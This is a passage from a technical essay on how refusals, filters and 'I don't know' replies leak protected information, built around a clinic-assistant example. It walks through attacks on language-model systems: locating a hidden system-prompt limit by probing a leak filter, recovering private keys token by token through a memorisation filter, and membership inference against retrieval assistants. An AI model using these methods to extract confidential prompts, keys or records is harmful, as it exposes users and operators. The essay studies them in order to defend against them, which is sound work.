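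Rounding would probably weaken this attack, since it relies on a match to six decimals. Identifying one of 50,000 tokens takes up to 15.6 bits, and a logprob between −10 and 0 with two decimals carries at most 10. Computing a separate scale for each token is an easy way to remove the cause, since other users' text then no longer affects the conversion. Several frameworks for running language models already do this by default, but Foerster and colleagues found four popular ones with settings that share a scale across the batch. In three of those four, a shared scale was the default for at least one mode.

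## Why a refusal can disclose what it withholds

An operator who doesn't trust rounding can withhold the answer altogether. The clinic's manager could have the assistant decline sensitive questions about Daniel Weller. The argument for this sounds even simpler than the one for rounding: a refusal contains nothing about Weller, so nobody can learn anything about him from it. That conclusion needs two premises:

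1. The text of the refusal contains no restricted information.
2. The decision to refuse does not depend on restricted information.

A fixed sentence such as "I can't help with that" satisfies the first premise. The second is easy to overlook, and it often fails when the system looks at the secret to decide whether to protect it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the leak. If s stands for "the secret is true", then

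odds of s after a refusal = odds of s before × Pr(refusal | s) / Pr(refusal | not s)

If the system refuses equally often whether s is true or false, the ratio of the two refusal rates is 1 and the user learns nothing about s from a refusal. If it refuses only when s is true, one refusal makes the user certain that s is true.

### The maximum of three numbers

Suppose a database records how many times each of three patients visited a clinic last year, and the three numbers, a, b and c, are all different. Users may ask for the maximum of any group but must not learn any one patient's number. A user asks for the maximum of all three and gets 9. This doesn't reveal any patient's number, because any of the three could be the 9. The user then asks for the maximum of a and b.

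A guard program checks the true answer before releasing it. If the answer is 9, the user can't tell whether a or b is the 9, so the guard releases it. If the answer is lower, c must be the 9, so the guard refuses to answer.

| a | b | c | Maximum of a and b | Guard's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 9 | Answers |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 9 | Answers |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 7 | Refuses |

The guard refuses exactly when c is 9, so anyone who knows this rule learns from a refusal that c is 9. In the last row, the refusal hides only the 7 and reveals c as fully as the answer would have.

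### Refusing without looking at the answer

*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), a journal version of work first published in 2005, provides the remedy. Its guard decides whether to refuse without using the true answer. It checks every database that fits the queries and answers so far, and refuses if the next answer would expose a number in any of them. In the example, the numbers might be 4, 7 and 9, so the guard always refuses to give the maximum of a and b.

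The user could do the same calculation and predict the refusal, so it tells them nothing new. Such a rule is called a *simulatable refusal rule*. UT Austin's *Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides, notes that guards using such rules provably don't leak the actual data values through their decisions. Their answers still carry information. The 9 shows that none of the three patients made more than nine visits.

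The drawback is extra refusals. If each number is equally likely to be the largest, the original guard refuses a third of the time and the simulatable one refuses every time, so two-thirds of the simulatable guard's refusals withhold an answer that would have exposed nobody's number. The order of the questions also matters. A user who first asks for the maximum of a and b gets an answer, but can't then get the maximum of all three, because a higher result would expose c.

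*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a guard that treats each refusal as an answer that carries information. The guard computes everything a user could infer from the refusal, adds this to what the user has learned from earlier answers and refusals, and checks each new query against the total. The method covers sums, maxima and minima, but applying it requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

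Both remedies depend on an accurate record of what the user knows. Suppose a user has read in the clinic's newsletter that the busiest of the three patients made nine visits. The guard has no record of this, so it will answer a first question about a and b with 7, and the user will know that c is 9. Two users can also work out c by asking one question each and sharing the answers.

### Controlled query evaluation

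The same problem arises with facts of any kind. In 1983 George Sicherman, Wiebren de Jonge and Reind van de Riet studied it in *Answering Queries Without Revealing Secrets*, and the field that followed became known as *controlled query evaluation*. A program called a censor checks each query against a list of secrets and a log of what the user presumably already knows. If the true answer is too revealing, the censor refuses or returns a false answer, which researchers call lying.

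In *Refusal in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert define a censor as safe if, for every true secret, there is another possible database in which the secret is not true and which would have produced the same replies to all the user's queries. *Controlled Query Evaluation through Epistemic Dependencies* (2024) keeps this standard and cites earlier findings that censors built on such a test are more secure than others.

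Suppose "Weller has diabetes" is on the list of secrets, and the database can answer every question with "yes" or "no". A truthful "yes" would reveal the secret, while a truthful "no" would be harmless. If the censor refused only when the true answer was "yes", Ana could read every refusal as "yes". The censor therefore has to refuse whichever answer is true.

Real files have gaps, which adds "I don't know" as a possible answer. Biskup and Weibert worked out when a censor that never lies must refuse:

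| Truthful answers that would reveal a secret | True answer is "yes" | True answer is "no" | File has no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" and "no" | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Only "yes" | Refuses | "No" | Refuses |
| Only "no" | "Yes" | Refuses | Refuses |
| Neither | "Yes" | "No" | "I don't know" |

The three refusals in the last column serve only to disguise the other four. Biskup and Weibert showed that a safe censor needs at least three such extra refusals if it never lies and users know both the list of secrets and the censor's rules.

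Their standard requires only that the secret might be untrue, however unlikely that is. Suppose that 10 of the clinic's 100 patients have diabetes, 85 don't, and the other five have no information about it in their files. If Ana asks about each patient, the censor refuses 15 times, and 10 of those refusals concern patients with diabetes. If she knows Weller is a patient, a refusal about him raises her estimate of the chance that he has diabetes from 10% to 67%. The censor still meets the standard, because his file might be one of the five.

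*Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) describes a database guard that lets the operator limit how confident a user may become about hidden data. In its simplified hospital example, everyone has a 5% chance of lung cancer. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Suppose a researcher's estimate for Carl, a smoker, must stay below 50%, and the researcher already knows that Carl's mother has cancer. Carl's father also smokes, so the father's chance is 30%, which puts Carl's at 49.5%. If the researcher now asks whether the father has cancer, a "no" would lower Carl's figure to 45% and a "yes" would raise it to 60%. If the guard rejected the question only when the answer was "yes", the researcher could infer the 60% from the refusal, so the guard has to reject the question either way.

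### What lying costs

A lying censor can answer only "yes" or "no", and it answers "no" whenever a truthful "yes" would reveal a secret, such as that a person has diabetes. It also answers "no" for people without diabetes, so the answer doesn't reveal that the censor is hiding anything.

Combined questions cause trouble for a censor that lies. Suppose diabetes and epilepsy are both secret, and Weller has diabetes. Ana asks whether he has at least one of them. A truthful "yes" doesn't reveal which, so a careless censor gives it. She then asks about diabetes. "Yes" would reveal the secret, and "no" would imply that he has epilepsy, which is also secret. To avoid this, the censor should have denied from the start that he had either condition. A lying censor therefore has to protect every "at least one of these" combination of secrets, even where the truth would do no harm. A refusing censor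 could truthfully confirm that Weller has at least one of the two conditions and then refuse to answer about each one separately.

In *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases*, Biskup and Weibert (2005) call a case with no safe answer a "hopeless situation" for lying. They propose a censor that normally protects secrets by lying but refuses in these cases whatever the true answer is, so the refusal reveals nothing about that answer. Combining the two methods can also let through more correct answers than lying or refusing alone.

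Lying also makes the system less useful to honest users. Biskup and Weibert mention doctors and nurses who need reliable information to choose the right medication. A false "no" about an allergy could injure a patient, whereas after a refusal the doctor at least knows to look elsewhere. If everyone gets the same answer, a user who knows the rule learns as little from a "no" as from a refusal, so the only effect lying adds is that it can mislead people who don't know the rule.

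### When users don't know what is secret

In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti sort censors by whether users know the list of secrets, whether the censor refuses, lies or does both, and what kind of secret it protects. A *potential secret* needs protection only if it is true. For example, if "Weller has diabetes" is a potential secret, Ana may learn that he doesn't have diabetes, but not that he does. A *secrecy* needs protection whether it is true or false, so if the same statement were a secrecy, Ana must not learn whether he has diabetes. These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 cases.

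When users don't know which information is secret, a refusal is harder to interpret, so a censor needs fewer extra refusals to disguise the necessary ones than when users do know. *For Unknown Secrecies Refusal is Better Than Lying* (Biskup, 2000) compared refusing with lying in this setting and found that refusing protected the same secrets and could give more useful answers.

That advantage lasts only while the list stays hidden. *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two employees, Bobby and Danny, who share a postcode. Bobby's state of residence is secret. Anyone who knows that people with the same postcode live in the same state could look up Danny's state, so the system also blanks out Danny's postcode. But a user who realises why that field is blank can conclude that the postcodes match. Danny's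 record still shows California, so Bobby must live there too. Pappachan and colleagues therefore assume that users can't tell which blanks the system created.

The clinic could not easily rely on such an assumption. Ana can guess that a clinic treats diagnoses as secret. The list of specially protected patients is harder to guess, but it is also restricted information, because anyone on it must be a patient. If the assistant gives a special refusal for names on the list, Ana can find out who is on it by trying names.

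### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Officials often use a fixed reply to keep a refusal from disclosing a secret. When asked whether a particular warship carries nuclear weapons, a navy may say it can "neither confirm nor deny" that it does. The wording is neutral, but it protects the secret only if officials also use it for ships without nuclear weapons.

Let p be the share of ships that carry nuclear weapons, and suppose officials always use the formula for those ships. Let q be the share of the other ships for which they use it too. When a journalist hears the formula, the chance that the ship is armed with nuclear weapons is

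p / (p + (1 − p) · q)

With 10 such ships in a fleet of 100, this gives:

| How often officials use the formula for the other 90 ships | Chance that a ship has nuclear weapons if they use it |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 10% of the time | 53% |
| Half the time | 18% |
| Always | 10% |

Only the last policy keeps the journalist from learning anything. It also stops the navy from reassuring the public about the 90 ships for which it has nothing to hide. Officials are most tempted to make exceptions when a denial would be most welcome, such as after a harbour accident. But if they deny the rumour whenever they truthfully can, people will take the next "neither confirm nor deny" as a yes.

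### Four replies from the clinic

Refusing is only one way the clinic's assistant can avoid answering. If Ana asks for a list of Weller's appointments, the assistant could reply "I can't discuss that", "No such patient" or "I don't know", or it could show an empty list. None of these replies contains an appointment, but they imply different things.

If the assistant says "I can't discuss that" when asked about Weller but replies differently to strangers' names, the refusal exposes him even though it contains no claim about him. The assistant then works as a yes/no oracle, as in the earlier example.

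Weller is a patient, so replying "No such patient" would be a lie. It would hide him well until something contradicted it, such as a booking page that won't register him because he already has an account. If the reply is used only for people who aren't patients, any other reply is evidence that the person is one.

"I don't know" means that the clinic lacks the information. Even when true, this answer can reveal a secret, as Biskup and Weibert point out. If staff leave the field for a patient's family doctor blank only in HIV cases, an honest "I don't know who his doctor is" reveals the diagnosis. A false "I don't know" is hard to detect in a database with many real gaps. Software from an Iowa State University project, described in a grant summary on Grantome, relies on this. It answers "Unknown" to every question within a protective "envelope" around the secrets and answers all other questions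 truthfully. The method suits medical histories better than appointments, because people expect a clinic to know its own schedule.

An empty list means that the search returned nothing Ana may see, either because Weller has no appointments or because the system removed them. But if the system answers "No such patient" for people without a file, an empty list shows that Weller has one.

A system can also drop some results and return the rest without comment. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes a cautious method for choosing what to drop when there are several ways to protect a secret. Suppose one record shows that patient 12 lives at Weller's address and another shows that patient 12 has diabetes. Hiding either record would be enough to protect the secret that Weller has diabetes. The cautious system returns only what every minimal way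 of censoring would allow, so it hides both. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but users lose a harmless fact.

To keep Weller's status hidden, the assistant has to give the same reply for him as for a stranger. It can do this with a simple rule: decline every question about a named person's records before looking anyone up. Ana can predict that refusal from her own question, so she learns nothing about Weller from it. However, the assistant will also refuse harmless questions, such as one from a caller who has the wrong clinic and wants to know whether their own file is there.

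## Refusals and filters in working AI systems

Declining before looking anyone up protects Daniel Weller but causes many unnecessary refusals. To reduce these, an operator can have the system compare each draft answer or incoming question with the protected data and block only the matches. Users may then learn about the data from what the system blocks. Researchers have tested this on filters for training data, logs of other users' queries, hidden prompts and retrieval stores.

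### Filters that block training data

A memorisation filter looks up each short run of output tokens in an index of the training data before the system shows them. If the filter finds a match, it blocks them or makes the model use a different token.

The filter blocks passages that exactly match the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that users can therefore infer that any passage the system produces was not in that data. This inference is always correct if the filter catches every exact match.

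A missing passage is weaker evidence, because the model may have given it a low probability. An attacker can reduce this doubt by writing a context in which the passage is by far the most likely continuation. If the model still fails to produce the passage 10% of the time when no filter interferes, the passage is ten times as likely to be missing if it was in the training data as if it was not. If the failure rate drops to 0.1%, it is a thousand times as likely to be missing. Where users can turn the filter off, the attacker can also compare the outputs with and without it.

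Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with millions of users. They sampled several years of changes to a popular code library and checked whether Copilot could write the new code with its filter on. It could for every change made after October 2021. The test made some errors on earlier changes, but the share it marked as absent from the training data rose noticeably that month. The researchers concluded that GitHub had probably last collected training data in October 2021, which matches the training cutoff of other OpenAI models of the time.

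GitHub had not published how the filter worked, and it seemed to block approximate matches as well as exact ones. A blocked output is therefore less informative, since the code may only resemble something in the training data. Code that gets through is still just as strong evidence that the training data contains no exact copy, because the filter should have blocked one.

To test whether a filter could expose a more dangerous secret than a collection date, Debenedetti and colleagues ran a simulation with GPT-Neo, a family of public language models. They built a filter that blocked every 20-token sequence in the models' training data, then added 1,000 private keys to the filter. A private key is a long random string that proves a user's identity to a server. The models had never trained on these keys, so anything an attacker learned about them came from the filter.

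The attacker knew only the standard header of a key file and recovered the rest one token at a time, which takes far fewer guesses than trying whole keys. A four-digit PIN takes up to 10,000 guesses if a lock checks all four digits together, but at most 40 if it confirms each digit separately. The attacker tried possible next tokens, starting with those most common in random data, and kept any that the filter seemed to block. Each test was over 99.9% accurate. After accepting a wrong token, the attacker soon found that no next token fitted and went back to try another.

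The attack recovered 90.3% of the keys with the smallest model (125 million parameters) and 89.8% with the largest (2.7 billion). It took between 338,000 and 376,000 queries on average, depending on the model. At ten queries a second, 340,000 queries take about nine and a half hours. A provider could notice that much traffic, but only the limit on queries would protect the key.

### Why private training does not help

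Training the model with differential privacy does not prevent this, because it protects only the model's weights, and the memorisation filter uses an index of the original records.

Suppose that Weller's record is the only one that contains a particular sentence. The system can never produce that sentence if his record is in the index, but it might if the record is absent. As with the floating-point noise described earlier, the guarantee cannot hold for any finite ε when an output is possible in one case and impossible in the other. The model still satisfies the guarantee, but the product that contains it does not.

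A filter applied before training can cause a similar failure. Developers often remove near-duplicates from their data, partly because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Debenedetti and colleagues planted 256 near-copies of one image in a training set, each close enough to the original for the filter to count it as a duplicate. The presence or absence of that one image then determined whether the filter kept the 256 near-copies.

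Debenedetti and colleagues trained 128 image classifiers on such data with differential privacy. When the usual analysis gave an ε of 1, their attack showed that the true value for the whole system was at least 7.5, so one record could change the probability of some results by a factor of at least 1,800, rather than at most 2.7. When the analysis gave 3, the true value was at least 22. The analysis was correct, but it covered only the data left after the duplicates were removed. They still recommend removing duplicates, because keeping them is a greater privacy risk.

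### Filters that compare users' queries

Some filters compare a new query with earlier ones instead of with training data. Their usual purpose is to stop people from fooling an image classifier by submitting many slightly altered versions of one picture. They store a fingerprint of each image and reject any new image that closely resembles an earlier one. Some pool the queries of all users, for the reason given earlier.

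Pooling lets any user check whether somebody else has submitted a particular image. Debenedetti and colleagues sent 1,000 images to such a system as if from ordinary users. They then submitted those images again, along with 1,000 new ones. The filter rejected every repeated image and none of the new ones, so the rejections showed which images had been submitted before.

The attacker needs a close copy of the image and learns only that someone submitted it, not who. Even this can reveal private information. If the clinic let patients upload photographs of their skin, a relative with a copy of Weller's photograph could find out whether anyone had submitted it. The filter doesn't follow a simulatable refusal rule because its decision depends on a log that users can't see.

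Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that the filter could wait for a random number of similar queries before rejecting one, but they did not test this. They also note that the same problem affects systems that recognise AI-written text by storing everything a language model writes. Anyone with a copy of a text could use such a system to check whether the model had written it for another user.

### Locating a hidden word limit

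A filter can also protect a system prompt by blocking any reply that reveals part of it. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tested this on an assistant that drafts emails, whose hidden prompt set a 100-word limit. The filter returned an empty reply whenever a draft answer appeared to leak information about the prompt.

A user who asked for the limit directly got an empty reply, but could also make the assistant repeat a sentence containing a guessed limit. The assistant repeated the sentence if the guess was far from 100, but if it was close, the filter treated the sentence as a leak and blocked it. A user could therefore locate the limit by trying guesses from 20 to 200 and noting which ones the filter blocked.

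The attack worked at every strictness setting that Jiang and colleagues tried. Changing the filter's strictness might widen or narrow the blocked range, but the range still has to include the true value. Before the search, an attacker who considers all 181 whole numbers from 20 to 200 equally likely has 7.5 bits of uncertainty about that value. A blocked range 10 numbers wide would reduce this to 3.3 bits, and the attacker could reasonably guess the middle of the range.

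### Answering from a dummy prompt

Jiang and colleagues propose answering instead of refusing. If PromptKeeper detects a leak, it discards the draft and has the model answer the question again with a *dummy prompt*, which is about as long as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the email test, the assistant then repeated every sentence it was given, whether or not the guess was close to 100, so its replies no longer showed where the limit was.

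To detect a leak, PromptKeeper calculates the average log-probability of the reply's tokens given the real prompt. The operator has already collected the same averages for two sets of replies, one written with the prompt and one without it, and PromptKeeper checks which set the new average fits better. The operator also chooses what share of leaking replies may pass as harmless, which was 5% in the main tests.

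The table shows how well attackers could reconstruct 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of customised assistants. The scores are token F1, the measure of overlap used earlier for prompt inversion. "Extraction requests" are messages an attacker sends to try to make the model reveal its prompt. For "ordinary questions", the attacker asks harmless questions about what the assistant does, and a trained model reconstructs the prompt from the answers.

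| Protection | Llama, extraction requests | Llama, ordinary questions | Mistral, extraction requests | Mistral, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.6% | 59.2% | 37.2% |
| Telling the model to keep its prompt secret | 55.6% | 31.5% | 56.6% | 34.3% |
| Rewriting suspicious queries | 48.8% | 31.9% | 52.4% | 33.5% |
| Regenerating replies that resemble the prompt | 25.7% | 31.2% | 30.9% | 33.8% |
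| PromptKeeper | 13.2% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% |
| No system prompt at all | 12.6% | 22.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |

The last row shows the lowest score a defense could realistically reach, which is above zero because unrelated prompts share many common words. PromptKeeper came within about half a percentage point of that score against extraction requests. Ordinary questions still revealed some information, especially on Mistral, where the gap was about six points.

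To use the method, the operator needs the log-probability of every token under the real prompt, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. The reference sets also have to match the prompt, so preparing them takes a lot of work when an assistant's hidden text changes with every question, as it does when the system retrieves documents. Jiang and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their demonstration with the word limit used a single prompt.

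An answer from the dummy prompt may also look different from the assistant's usual ones. If the email assistant normally keeps to 100 words, a user could infer from a longer reply that PromptKeeper has intervened. Generating a second answer also takes extra time, which a user could measure. Jiang and colleagues describe a version that switches to the dummy prompt partway through a reply instead of starting again.

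### When the model itself declines

A model instructed to protect a secret in its input may refuse more often when a user's message contains part of that secret. Its refusals can therefore leak information about the secret even without a filter.

In a small test reported in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) sent three models 20 requests that contained a fragment of the model's secret and 20 similar requests that did not. With the fragment present, one model refused 8 times, another refused 10 times and the third never refused. None of the models refused a request without the fragment.

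Taking these frequencies at face value, one can calculate the leak. Suppose an attacker gives even odds that a guessed fragment is right. For the model that refused 8 times, the chance of a refusal is 40% if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, or 20% overall. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, the mutual information is

h(0.2) − ½ · h(0.4) − ½ · h(0) = 0.722 − 0.485 − 0 = 0.24 bits

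The same calculation gives h(0.25) − ½ · h(0.5), or 0.31 bits, for the model that refused half the time. The third model leaked no measurable information in this test.

These averages combine two different outcomes. A single refusal makes the attacker certain that the guess is right, because the model never refuses when the guess is wrong. An answer leaves some doubt, which shrinks if the attacker repeats the request and the model decides independently each time. If the model answers all k requests, the chance that the guess is right is 0.6^k / (0.6^k + 1) for the first model and 0.5^k / (0.5^k + 1) for the second.

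| Answers in a row, no refusal | Chance the guess is right, first model | Chance the guess is right, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 3% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

If the guess is right, the first model refuses at least one of ten requests 99.4% of the time, and the second does so 99.9% of the time. So a model that refuses less than half the time can still work almost like a yes/no oracle.

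That conclusion depends heavily on the zero refusal rate on harmless requests, which 20 requests can't establish. A model that refused 14% of harmless requests would still refuse none of 20 about one time in 20. If 14% were the true rate, one refusal from the first model would raise the attacker's estimate from 50% to only 74%, and the mutual information would fall from 0.24 to 0.06 bits. Repetition would still help, but the attacker would need more requests. Starting from even odds also makes sense only if the secret has very few plausible values. A guess at part of a random string would start with much longer odds, and each reply would carry far less information.

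The two models are at least evidence that such a leak can arise without any filter, though the third suggests it doesn't always. The test covered three models and one secret, which is too few to estimate how common such leaks are.

### Refusals that contain the secret

Some refusals contain the secret. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, gave nine model configurations trade documents containing protected details, such as the names of an exporter and its customer. The models had instructions not to disclose these details, and the researchers tried to extract them. A protected value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials. In 27 of the 52, the model quoted the value while refusing the request. In the other 25, it complied with the request.

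This is direct disclosure, not a side channel. It matters to operators mainly because they would record those 27 failures as successes if they only counted refusals. This leak, unlike those above, is easy to find by searching the replies for the protected values. The risk varied greatly between models, and three of the nine configurations never leaked in these trials.

A model can't quote a value it never receives. In a related experiment, Lee and Lee placed a program between the database and the model to remove protected fields. Protected values appeared in 56 of 219 answers to hostile requests without the program, and in none with it. One small open model produced 47 of the 56. The program worked because the values were in labelled fields. It let the value through in all seven harder cases, such as when the value was inside free text.

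A model can also leak one secret while refusing to reveal another. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave models a confidential text and a password, and told them to reveal the text only to users who supplied the password. When users didn't supply it, the small model Qwen-3 4B revealed the text in 1.6% of 500 cases but printed the password in 36.0%. Anyone who saw the password could then use it to ask for the text.

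The four OpenAI models in the test printed neither, but they failed to give the text to 10% to 18% of users with the correct password. A refusal from these models therefore did not prove that a password was wrong. This made refusals slightly less informative to an attacker, but it also made the assistants less useful.

### "I don't know" from a retrieval assistant

An assistant that answers from a retrieval store should say when the store has no answer, because otherwise it may invent one. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) scores models on whether they decline when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer, and *RefusalBench* (2025) has them give a code for why they declined. Declining in these cases is honest, and it makes the reply depend on what is in the store.

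The secret in this case is whether the assistant has a particular document. An attacker who has a copy can ask about details that appear nowhere else. The assistant probably has the document if it answers correctly, and probably doesn't if it says "I don't know". The fact that an organisation holds a copy of a legal memo or a patient's letter may itself be confidential.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turned this into an attack with 30 questions per document. For n questions, the score is

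score = (number of correct answers − λ · number of "I don't know" replies) / n

An "I don't know" lowers the score by an amount set by the weight λ, while a wrong answer leaves it unchanged, because the researchers found "I don't know" to be the stronger sign that a document was missing. For each of three collections of scientific and medical texts, they tested 1,000 documents that were in the store and 1,000 that were not. They chose both groups at random, which avoids the differences in date that spoiled many tests on language models. Across four models, the AUC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 26% and 91% of the documents in the store.

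Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, got similar results with five broader questions. Their attack adds a point for each reply that contains a claim the document supports, subtracts a point for each "I don't know", and divides the total by the number of questions. For example, a stored document that produces four supported answers and one "I don't know" would score 0.6, while a missing document that produces four "I don't know" replies and one invented answer would score −0.8.

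On the same three collections, the AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, and the attack found 31% to 91% of the stored documents at a false-positive rate of 1%. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the earlier attack only five questions, it found no stored documents at that rate in 11 of 12 tests. Five short replies allow few possible scores, so many documents probably tied and the attacker could not set a threshold that separated them.

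Both attacks combine answers with refusals, so their success rates don't show how much the refusals reveal on their own. The questions also invited the assistant to reply "I don't know", which an ordinary user's question might not do. The attack works less well when the model can answer without the document, and Naseh and colleagues found many such cases because language models already know a good deal about published science. Questions about a private letter would be harder to answer from general knowledge, so the letter's presence might be easier to detect. *E-MIA* (2026) likewise argues that detection depends on whether a document contains specific details that a model can't guess.

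The attackers' questions are hard to block because they look like ordinary ones. A classifier built to recognise such attacks flagged 1.2% of the questions from Naseh and colleagues, and another caught about 6% of those from Nguyen and colleagues. A stricter detector caught more, but it also flagged up to 88% of harmless questions.

### Missing files and forbidden files

In these experiments, the assistant could use every document in the store for any user. Many organisations instead let each user see only some documents. As with the clinic's replies about appointments, the wording of a refusal can then reveal whether a file exists.

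The reply a user gets can depend on when the system checks permissions. Suppose Ana asks the clinic's assistant about a hospital's letter to Weller.

| When the system checks | The letter exists, but Ana may not see it | There is no such letter |
|---|---|---|
| After searching all documents | "I can't share that letter" | "I found no such letter" |
| Before searching, so that forbidden documents are left out | "I found no such letter" | "I found no such letter" |

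If the assistant checks Ana's access after searching, she learns that the letter exists without seeing a word of it. An assistant that checks first searches only what she may read, so the letter has no influence on the reply. This follows from the two designs, but none of the retrieval experiments described here measured how often assistants with access rules reveal a restricted document's existence this way.

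The evidence is better on whether forbidden content gets out. *PrivacyBench* (2025) tested assistants that searched first and then relied on the model to withhold secrets. The search returned documents containing a secret 62.8% of the time, and the assistants disclosed a secret in 15.8% of the conversations designed to draw it out. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, describes an experiment in which the database itself enforced access rules. Across 1,000 queries, the share that exposed another customer's data fell from 0.2% to zero. The survey also warns that a high refusal rate shows that the system follows its policy but does not show that the sensitive knowledge is gone.

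Some developers want to use refusals for access control. *PAGE-RAG* (2026), a design for answering questions about long documents, refuses whenever the retrieved evidence doesn't support an answer. The paper proposes extending this to private files and permission levels. That could work well if the system removes forbidden files before it judges the evidence. If it judges the evidence first and then shows a different reason for refusing when a file is forbidden, users can tell a forbidden file from a missing one.

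Checking first works only if the labels on the documents are right. If staff file Weller's letter under "general correspondence", the assistant may show it to anyone. The survey reports that some defences failed when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels at random. Another document might also mention the letter, so Ana may be unable to see the letter but able to read a diary entry that says it arrived on Tuesday.

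Like a lying censor, this design can mislead honest users. A nurse without permission to see the letter might take "I found no such letter" as proof that the hospital never wrote one. The assistant could instead say "I found nothing that you have access to", which is true whether or not the letter exists and gives the nurse a reason to ask a colleague. This wording protects Weller as long as the assistant also uses it when there is no letter.

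## What the answer alone still gives away

The clinic's manager could also delete the percentage and show only the answer. Ana would then have no digits to compare in an attack on the score. But the answer comes from the same calculation as the score, so it can depend on the same hidden data. Ana may be able to work out the missing number from how the answer changes, or ask the assistant for it.

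### Masking the scores

An operator who wants to keep showing scores can distort them instead. Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, designed a defence that alters a classifier's scores but never its predicted class. The attack model in a shadow-model attack is itself a classifier, and a small, well-chosen change to a classifier's input can mislead it. MemGuard makes such changes in three steps:

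1. The defender trains their own attack model to tell members of the training set from non-members by their scores.
2. For each query, the defender looks for a small change to the scores that leaves this attack model guessing at random. The top class must stay on top, and the scores must still add up to 1.
3. The defender applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a fixed budget.

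Suppose the true scores are 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and the change turns them into 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The absolute differences add up to 0.74, so a defender with a budget of 0.37 could apply this change half the time. The real attacker's model will differ from the defender's, but a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the other.

*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) found that MemGuard reduced the accuracy of score-based attacks to 50%, the same as guessing. It also showed that an attacker can infer membership without the scores.

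### Using stability in place of a score

The simplest attack without scores, the *gap attack*, labels a record a member if the model classifies it correctly. On equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

1/2 + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) / 2

For the Google-built shopping model described earlier, with accuracies of 99.9% and 65.9%, the gap attack would be right 67% of the time.

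To do better, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how much they had to change a record before the model's answer changed. For logistic regression, this gives exactly the same information as the score. The distance from an input to the boundary between the two classes is

φ(p) / √(w₁² + w₂²)

where φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), as before. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.8 and −0.5, an input with a score of 0.75 lies 1.16 units from the boundary, and one with a score of 0.97 lies 3.68 units away. An attacker who can measure the distance can therefore calculate the hidden score, up to a constant factor.

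In a neural network the relationship is only approximate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried shifting or rotating a picture slightly, adding random noise and counting how often the label stayed the same, and searching for the nearest input with a different label. They used a shadow model to decide how stable a label had to be to count as a sign of membership. The table compares the gap attack, an attack that uses all the scores, and the best single attack that uses only labels (noise for the last four rows, distance for the images).

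| Data | Gap attack | All scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in 100 classes | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Places people visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census records | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

MemGuard didn't protect against the label-only attacks, because it distorts the scores but leaves every label unchanged. It held score-based attacks to 50% accuracy, but that figure was misleading, because an attacker who ignored the scores and used the gap attack would still have been right 67% of the time on the shopping records.

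These results also cast doubt on an earlier finding about rounding. When Shokri and colleagues removed the scores altogether, their attack's accuracy fell to 66% on shopping records and 73% on hospital stays, almost the same as the gap attack's. But a different attack could recover most of the lost accuracy.

An attack that sees only the answer needs more queries than one that sees confidence scores. On images, the attacker needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the score-based attack, at a cost of roughly 25 cents. Fewer than 100 queries were enough to beat the gap attack by four percentage points. The attacks on the other kinds of data used 10,000 queries each. An operator could limit queries per account, but an attacker can open more accounts.

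Reducing overfitting doesn't always help either. Developers often train image classifiers on shifted copies of each picture, which makes the model more accurate on new pictures. In one experiment this raised accuracy from 49.7% to 58.7%, but it also made the attack that used shifted pictures more successful. The model had learned to recognise shifted copies of its training pictures, which is what the attack tested for.

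### How many people a label exposes

These figures are all average accuracies on small training sets with heavy overfitting. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) found in *OSLO* that earlier label-only attacks could hardly ever identify a member with confidence. On a hundred-class image model, the best of these attacks identified 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

One attack that uses only the model's answer found 6.7% of members with a single query per picture. It first trains substitute models on similar data, then alters each picture just enough to fool substitutes that never trained on it. If the target model still classifies the altered picture correctly, it probably trained on the original. Because the amount of change is set separately for each picture, the attack doesn't mistake a picture for training data merely because it is easy to classify. The likelihood-ratio attack,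 which uses scores, found 27.6% of members on a similar task, although the models differed. Hiding the scores seems to protect many, but not all, of the people whom a score-based attack would expose.

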